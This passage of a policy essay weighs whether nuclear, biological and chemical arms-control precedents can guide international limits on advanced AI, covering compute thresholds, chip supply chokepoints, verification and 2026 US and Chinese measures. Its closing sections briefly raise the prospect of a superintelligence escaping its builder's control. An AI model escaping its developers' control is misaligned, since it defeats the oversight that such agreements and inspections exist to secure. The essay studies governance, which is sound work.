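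Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) make a different case for acting early in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. The Arms Control Association's journal published the article, but the views are the writers' own. They focus on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and argue that AI companies can now alter global security faster than governments can write rules, and that decisions about releasing a model directly affect the risk from such weapons. They want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together "before today's choices become tomorrow's constraints".

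Expert meetings on AI resemble the scientists' meetings of the 1970s. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in April 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. An earlier AI conference there produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risk. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think professional disapproval is too weak a restraint when a technology promises large profits or military advantages.

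James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". He sets three conditions for any agreement on AI: governments must perceive the same danger, they must agree that it needs action, and only a few should take part. He thinks China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and that China might negotiate only to slow the United States down. He says that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

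Lewis credits the Cuban missile crisis with creating the shared fear that led to a generation of agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that the two superpowers signed their first agreements on nuclear danger within nine months of the crisis and that China's leaders have had no such experience. The superpowers had paused nuclear tests in 1958, before the crisis, but the pause collapsed, and although Nixon renounced biological weapons without a crisis, he gave up little by doing so. Neither case shows that, before a scare, rivals will accept limits that require a large sacrifice. If Lewis is right, governments are least likely to agree when Miotti and Shaw want them to act.

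He also argues that AI makes biological weapons easier to design but no easier to use. This is less reassuring about terrorists than about armies, because terrorists may care less about unpredictable effects.

Some critics think an agreement would be harmful even if governments could reach one. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from AI's potential to increase a state's power. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises the United States to talk with China but sign no agreement. It cites Japan's departure from the naval treaties in the 1930s, after other countries had planned their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet case is a strong argument against an AI treaty without inspectors, but a much weaker one against a treaty like Scher's,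 which depends on them.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the nuclear comparison is steering AI policy off course, and notes that a commission advising Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI. She does find one parallel useful, which is that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions. However, a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent to public release. She wants to give the US government time to deal with the threats.

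In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to historical analogies more generally, arguing that people tend to choose comparisons with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed to control. The warning is fair, because an arms race that ended in full nuclear war would have left nobody to draw lessons from it. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude that governments should regulate AI at home before attempting international frameworks.

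### What governments have done

American restraint began with a company, Anthropic. Herzog and colleagues recount that in April 2026 it restricted public access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. The restriction resembled the gene-splicing pause of 1974, except that one developer acted alone.

A June executive order then called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls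 the result a licensing system in practice. The arrangement is now closer to the American rule on heritable editing, under which a trial cannot begin without a regulator's review, than to a voluntary pause.

Several AI bills are before Congress, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the first three in the table, each of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the fourth.

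| Bill | Distinctive provisions | Closest earlier restraint |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Safety oversight of gene splicing |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Review of medical trials |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Inspections combined with numerical limits |
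| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced development | A ban on possession combined with a moratorium |

These bills would regulate AI through national law, as countries did with human cloning. They would not by themselves stop a developer in China.

The main American measure against China is export controls on advanced chips, which began in 2022. They are a form of non-proliferation through a chokepoint and work much like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls, but they also aim to keep the United States ahead of China. In January 2025 President Joe Biden's administration extended the controls worldwide with a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a version of the tiers. It warned that tight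 controls would make American companies lose foreign markets, a pressure that also weakens other supplier regimes. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology already public would be exempt. Like NPT+, the draft separates using a model from possessing it, but it includes no promise to share the benefits.

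The two governments have agreed on very little. In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that it was the first time China had said so. The statement restricts only a narrow use of AI and includes no verification, and neither leader had an obvious reason to want AI to control these decisions. Brookings, another American think tank, points out that it was not a formal agreement. The NPT's members did not take the subject further at their 2026 conference, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

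Brookings proposes a regular dialogue in which the two governments would explain how they identify and handle particular risks, and contact each other about urgent developments. The dialogue would not set any limits. Its nearest precedent is the annual reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody checks and many members neglect.

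## How advanced AI differs from the earlier technologies

Most earlier rules covered things that had limited civilian use and that inspectors could weigh, count or photograph. Advanced AI is different, and some of the differences seriously weaken particular precedents. Others matter less than critics suppose, and a few make AI easier to restrain than nuclear weapons were.

### Civilian value and private developers

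AI's civilian value mainly weakens the case for using the NPT as a model. Most civilian nuclear technology sits in isolated plants, while AI companies sell general-purpose software to almost every industry. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The bans on human cloning and orbital bombs did not require anyone to give up anything of comparable civilian value.

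A rule on the largest training runs would leave most present uses of AI alone, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves most of chemistry alone. Scher and colleagues would let data centres keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. But companies are investing so heavily in AI partly because they expect better models, which a cap on training would prevent.

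Private companies build the leading AI models, whereas the US and Soviet governments owned every missile they promised to scrap, so their missile treaties are a weaker precedent for AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments.

Private development of advanced AI is a smaller obstacle to international limits than it seems. International inspectors already visit private chemical plants, and a government can compel its own companies by law. Klyman and Piliero also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Winning the companies' support would be harder. Chemical firms supported inspections partly because staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention would have cost them sales, whereas a cap on training would limit the AI companies' main product.

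### Models that anyone can copy

Nuclear safeguards rely on accounting that might reveal when plutonium has been stolen. This accounting has no equivalent for finished AI models, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Paul Scharre said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) that "all it takes is one person to leak the model".

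Many developers publish their weights deliberately. Estimates of how far these open models trail the best closed ones depend on the test:

- In overall capability, the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.
- In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months. A British government institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
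- On tests whose questions are secret, *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months, against four to six on public tests. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public tests may flatter open models.

Even the longest of these gaps is under a year. A developer who withholds a model because of its hacking ability can therefore expect an open equivalent within months, and users can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

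Governments can argue that they should act before a model exists, because they cannot recall it afterwards. Anyone who copies the weights also still needs the chips to run thousands of instances at once or to train a successor. The need for chips is a weaker barrier to misuse by small groups, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware were a year or less behind the best models.

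### No agreed line and no agreed danger

The test ban treaty of 1996 forbids any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, and the IAEA's inspectors know which materials to count. Nobody has a comparable definition of a dangerous AI system. Klyman and Piliero point out that a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They contrast this with a hard line between peaceful and military nuclear work, but that line is less clear than they suggest, because the NPT permits enrichment and reprocessing.

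The Biological Weapons Convention forbids hostile purposes, so it doesn't need a technical threshold for what is banned. The same approach to AI would cover people who misuse it, but not a well-meaning developer who loses control of a system. Many proposals therefore set a threshold for training compute instead, because officials can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do.

Training compute is an imperfect substitute for a direct measure of a model's abilities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a limit of 10²⁶ would have missed one of the strongest models of 2025. The same limit would have covered xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and scored slightly lower. Both compute figures are speculative. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that some models gain new abilities without new training, by computing for longer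 when they answer.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests revising the compute limit regularly. An expert panel would lower it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than its predecessors. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission change its compute thresholds without a full vote in parliament. Such a panel could keep the limit up to date, but it could respond only after someone had trained a more efficient model.

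People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it has not caused a catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima. If Lewis is right that rivals agree only after a shared fright, agreement on AI will be especially hard to reach. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager told CyberScoop that negotiators could not know what rules they would need, because nobody knew what the technology would do. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, thought the discussion was perhaps ahead of its time, but said that people who wanted controls were asking whether the world had to wait for a catastrophe.

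Governments and scientists have sometimes acted before a disaster. The Outer Space Treaty, the gene-splicing pause and the call against mirror bacteria all came before any disaster of the kind they were meant to prevent, though most of the participants gave up little. The bombing of Hiroshima was not enough by itself to produce an agreement on nuclear weapons, since the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT came 23 years later.

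Daley proposes a bargain that would need less agreement. The United States and China would declare large training runs to each other in advance and let monitors check them, with no limits on either side. Both governments would have to want fewer surprises, but they would not have to agree about the risk of extinction. However, a government that expected a lasting advantage from getting ahead would have little reason to declare its training runs.

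### Negotiations that take years

The Biological Weapons Convention took only four years from first proposal to signature. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban.

The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that rate continued through four years of treaty talks, the largest training run would use about 625 times as much compute at the end as at the start. Any compute thresholds fixed when talks began would be out of date before the treaty took effect.

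Governments can move faster when they want to. The partial test ban came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, but negotiators managed this only by leaving out underground tests. Governments can also start the slow technical work before they settle the politics. Daley suggests that government agencies, laboratories and chip makers start testing monitoring methods now, in short cycles, so that a method is ready if leaders decide they want an agreement. This would shorten the delay but not remove it, because leaders would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

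### Compute as a chokepoint

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. To estimate how many of them a large training run needs, divide the total number of operations by what one chip can do in the time available. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H100, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needs:

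10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

A cluster of that size is an industrial installation, and its chips alone would cost roughly $1 billion at about $34,000 per H100. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency triples each year, the number of chips needed to match the original model falls by two-thirds annually. The table also shows slower and faster rates.

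| Years later | Efficiency doubles each year | Triples | Grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 14,500 | 9,600 | 2,900 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 3,200 | 290 |
| 3 | 3,600 | 1,100 | 29 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 360 | 3 |

The figures assume the same chips throughout, but the performance of a new chip has also grown about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). If both trends continued, the number of chips in the tripling column would fall to about 260 after three years and about 55 after four.

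Nuclear inspectors have not faced a comparable fall in the material needed for a bomb. If the plutonium required had shrunk to a third each year, the IAEA's 8 kg figure would have dropped below 100 grams after four years. If AI training efficiency improves threefold a year, the 16 H100s that Scher's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could train a model as capable as the original after just under seven years, or after a little over three if it improves tenfold a year.

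### Checking the example against 2026 data

A threefold annual gain is near the low end of recent estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three from the falling price of running open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent range from two to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at how much less compute developers need to match what others have already done. It finds a gain of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data.

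The compute needed to reach a given level of capability can fall quickly. In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch's capability index against GPT-5's 150. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and the two models may not be typical.

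Developers who are catching up can also take shortcuts that the leader cannot, such as distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A treaty that stopped anyone from training stronger models would also leave these developers without new models to learn from, so the fastest rates of catching up might not continue.

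*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from new algorithms depend heavily on scale. A common estimate of the total gain over a decade is 22,000-fold, but for very small runs, of about 10¹⁶ operations, the paper estimates that it could be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. A secret developer with few chips might therefore benefit less from new algorithms. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so they provide little direct evidence about runs a hundred million times larger.

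The chip data weaken the example further. Its 29,000 chips are about 0.15 per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by then, with a median of 660,000, enough for 22 such runs at the same time. An inspector who began counting today would have to find many chips that their owners had already hidden from one government.

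Data centres have also outgrown the example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, which could finish the run in 36 days. According to Epoch AI, that site has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could finish the run in about two and a half days if its owner used all of it for one job. Only one company had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations by February 2025, but Epoch AI's extrapolation of past trends gave about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

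A run of this size may even be too small to detect. At about 1,000 watts per chip, 29,000 chips need roughly 29 megawatts, or about 60 if they use as much power per unit of output as Horinger does. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find. Intelligence agencies have better tools, but even they have little margin for detecting a run this small, and any gain in efficiency would reduce it further.

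The chokepoint therefore works much better for keeping the largest runs visible than for stopping others from reproducing what the leaders did two or three years ago. The largest runs are growing, so they will probably stay visible for as long as developers need ever more compute to lead. By the faster estimates, preventing others from reproducing older work may soon be impossible.

### Can inspectors check an AI agreement?

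In 2023 Mauricio Baker of Stanford University drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from the nuclear record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, he considered only models trained on thousands of specialised chips, with checks built into the chips themselves. He argued that governments could reduce three obstacles to a size that nuclear negotiators had managed:

- **Secrecy.** Companies and armies would fear spies. But nearly all states have told inspectors where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the superpowers even told each other where they kept nuclear missiles. If engineers could check a chip without revealing what it had computed, the remaining risk would be familiar.
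- **Cost.** By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.
- **Lack of precedent.** The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Governments could likewise start with a partial system for AI and expand it later.

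Baker's argument held only if years of preparation came first. Baker did not claim that governments would want such a treaty, and thought they were less willing to pay for verification of AI than of nuclear weapons.

Later work has filled in much of the practical detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras, without waiting for new hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared satellite images, records from equipment suppliers and protection for whistleblowers. Where no method gives enough assurance, Scher and colleagues would have the chips switched off and have inspectors check that they stay off.

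But some of this work weakens Baker's starting assumption that dangerous training needs a large central site. A ban on large runs would encourage cheats to spread a run over many small sites. CyberScoop described an early case from 2022, in which the company Together trained a model on assorted chips linked by slow internet connections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that this would make inspections for hidden clusters less effective. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still work, because they do not depend on finding a large site.

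Daley raises a more fundamental objection, that better monitoring tools could make an agreement harder to reach. This builds on Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can reveal too much. To confirm that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might need data on chips, network traffic and how heavily the site is used. An AI system could combine these with hiring records and power use to work out a rival's research schedule. The rival would then share less, which would increase doubt about its compliance and lead the other side to demand more access.

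Daley proposes designing monitors that report only whether a country is complying, and letting that country check what they collected. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks. Whether the method would work against a hostile state "remains conjecture", so the most important of Baker's preparations is still incomplete.

Timing is another difficulty. Daley warns that monitors would be too late if they detected a forbidden training run after someone had copied the finished model. The run in the example would take 100 days on 29,000 chips, but could take under three days at a site like Colossus 2. Monthly visits would be far too infrequent, so monitors would have to watch large sites continuously. The IAEA already watches some nuclear plants continuously with cameras, but it does not have to react within days to what they show.

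Baker's nuclear comparison still looks reasonable for large, declared data centres, but these are a shrinking part of the problem unless governments also control the supply of chips.

### Differences that could make restraint easier

The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear equipment was. Nearly all of these chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build, and three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers used over 90 per cent of that memory in 2025. Copying TSMC is much harder for a state than mining its own uranium and copying a centrifuge design, as Pakistan did to build a bomb.

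China is trying to make its own AI chips because American export controls limit what it can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory should meanwhile grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that Nvidia's total computing power will be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. If the forecast is right, the chokepoint in chip supply will last for several more years. But the United States and its allies control it, and China has little reason to accept a treaty that would make that control permanent.

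Large data centres are also easy to see. The biggest, at New Carlisle in Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites using permits, company announcements and satellite images, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment on the roof. It expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A small research group has used public sources to do work that once took an intelligence agency, although most of the owners are not trying to hide their sites. Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are computing.

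The last helpful difference is that an uncontrolled AI system could harm its own builder. A nuclear weapon threatens mainly its target, but a builder that lost control of a superintelligence would be no better off than if a rival had built it first.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters only if builders believe it. Suppose that a state values a controllable superintelligence at 100 and the harm from an uncontrolled one at 1,000, and puts the chance of losing control at p. If its rival is holding back, building is worth:

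100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

This is negative once p exceeds about 9 per cent, so a government that puts the danger at 20 per cent would prefer that nobody built the system, while one that puts it at 2 per cent would go ahead. The true danger affects the choice only by influencing the government's estimate.

Even a worried government might build advanced AI if it expected its rival to do so, because holding back would no longer remove the danger. For both to hold back, each has to believe in the risk and believe that the other does too. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria had no rival to worry about. Expressing the belief is evidently not enough, since OpenAI's leaders publicly warned about superintelligence in 2023 and the company has continued to build more capable models.

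### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe applied their two tests to AI and predicted that attempts to control it would face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian AI systems look alike from outside and differ, if at all, only in their code. AI is also spreading through armies and economies, so an inspector who examined the code could learn much that is unrelated to the inspection. The two tests therefore place AI in the dead zone, with cyber weapons and modern satellites.

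The prediction is convincing for military uses of AI, but less so for large training runs. Under an agreement on training, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, rather than military software from civilian software. Engineers may be able to make training easier to distinguish. Scher and colleagues propose limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which would hamper large-scale training more than ordinary use. If this worked, training could be identified even though AI is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe find that states often reached agreements in that situation, with restricted inspections or none. No government has tried this with AI, and inspectors would still have to enter the buildings that house the chips to check the connections between them.

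Daley places AI compute between missile silos and biotechnology. The closest earlier technology in fact changes from one difference to the next.

| Feature of AI | Closest earlier technology | Where the resemblance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Large civilian value | Chemicals | Armies had only a small role for gas but want AI for many tasks |
| Private developers | Chemicals | Few chemical firms depended on a product that the treaty banned |
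| Weights that anyone can copy | Microbes, which regrow from a tiny sample | Growing and handling microbes takes skill, while copying a file takes almost none |
| No clear line | Biotechnology | A well-meaning AI developer could also cause the disaster |
| Disputed danger, no disaster yet | Mirror bacteria | Nobody was earning money from mirror bacteria |
| Rapid progress | Gene editing, which went from new tool to edited babies in about six years | AI developers release stronger models several times a year |
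| Scarce input | Nuclear weapons | The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink each year |
| Large visible sites | Missile silos | A silo has one purpose |
| Danger to the builder | Biological weapons | Generals could see how an epidemic might spread back to their own side |

AI resembles nuclear technology mainly in the inputs needed to make it, but once a model exists, it is more like biology. Proposals that copy the IAEA therefore work best before and during training, and least well after a model is released.

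For that later stage, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of capability. Klyman and Piliero cite, for example, the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which restrained how warships manoeuvred near each other without limiting the ships. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents also promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although neither could stop the other from learning to hack. Such rules need no inspectors inside a data centre, because victims can see the effects. But like the 1925 ban on using gas, they have the weakness that a violation becomes visible only after it has done harm, which could be too late if an AI system might escape its builder's control.
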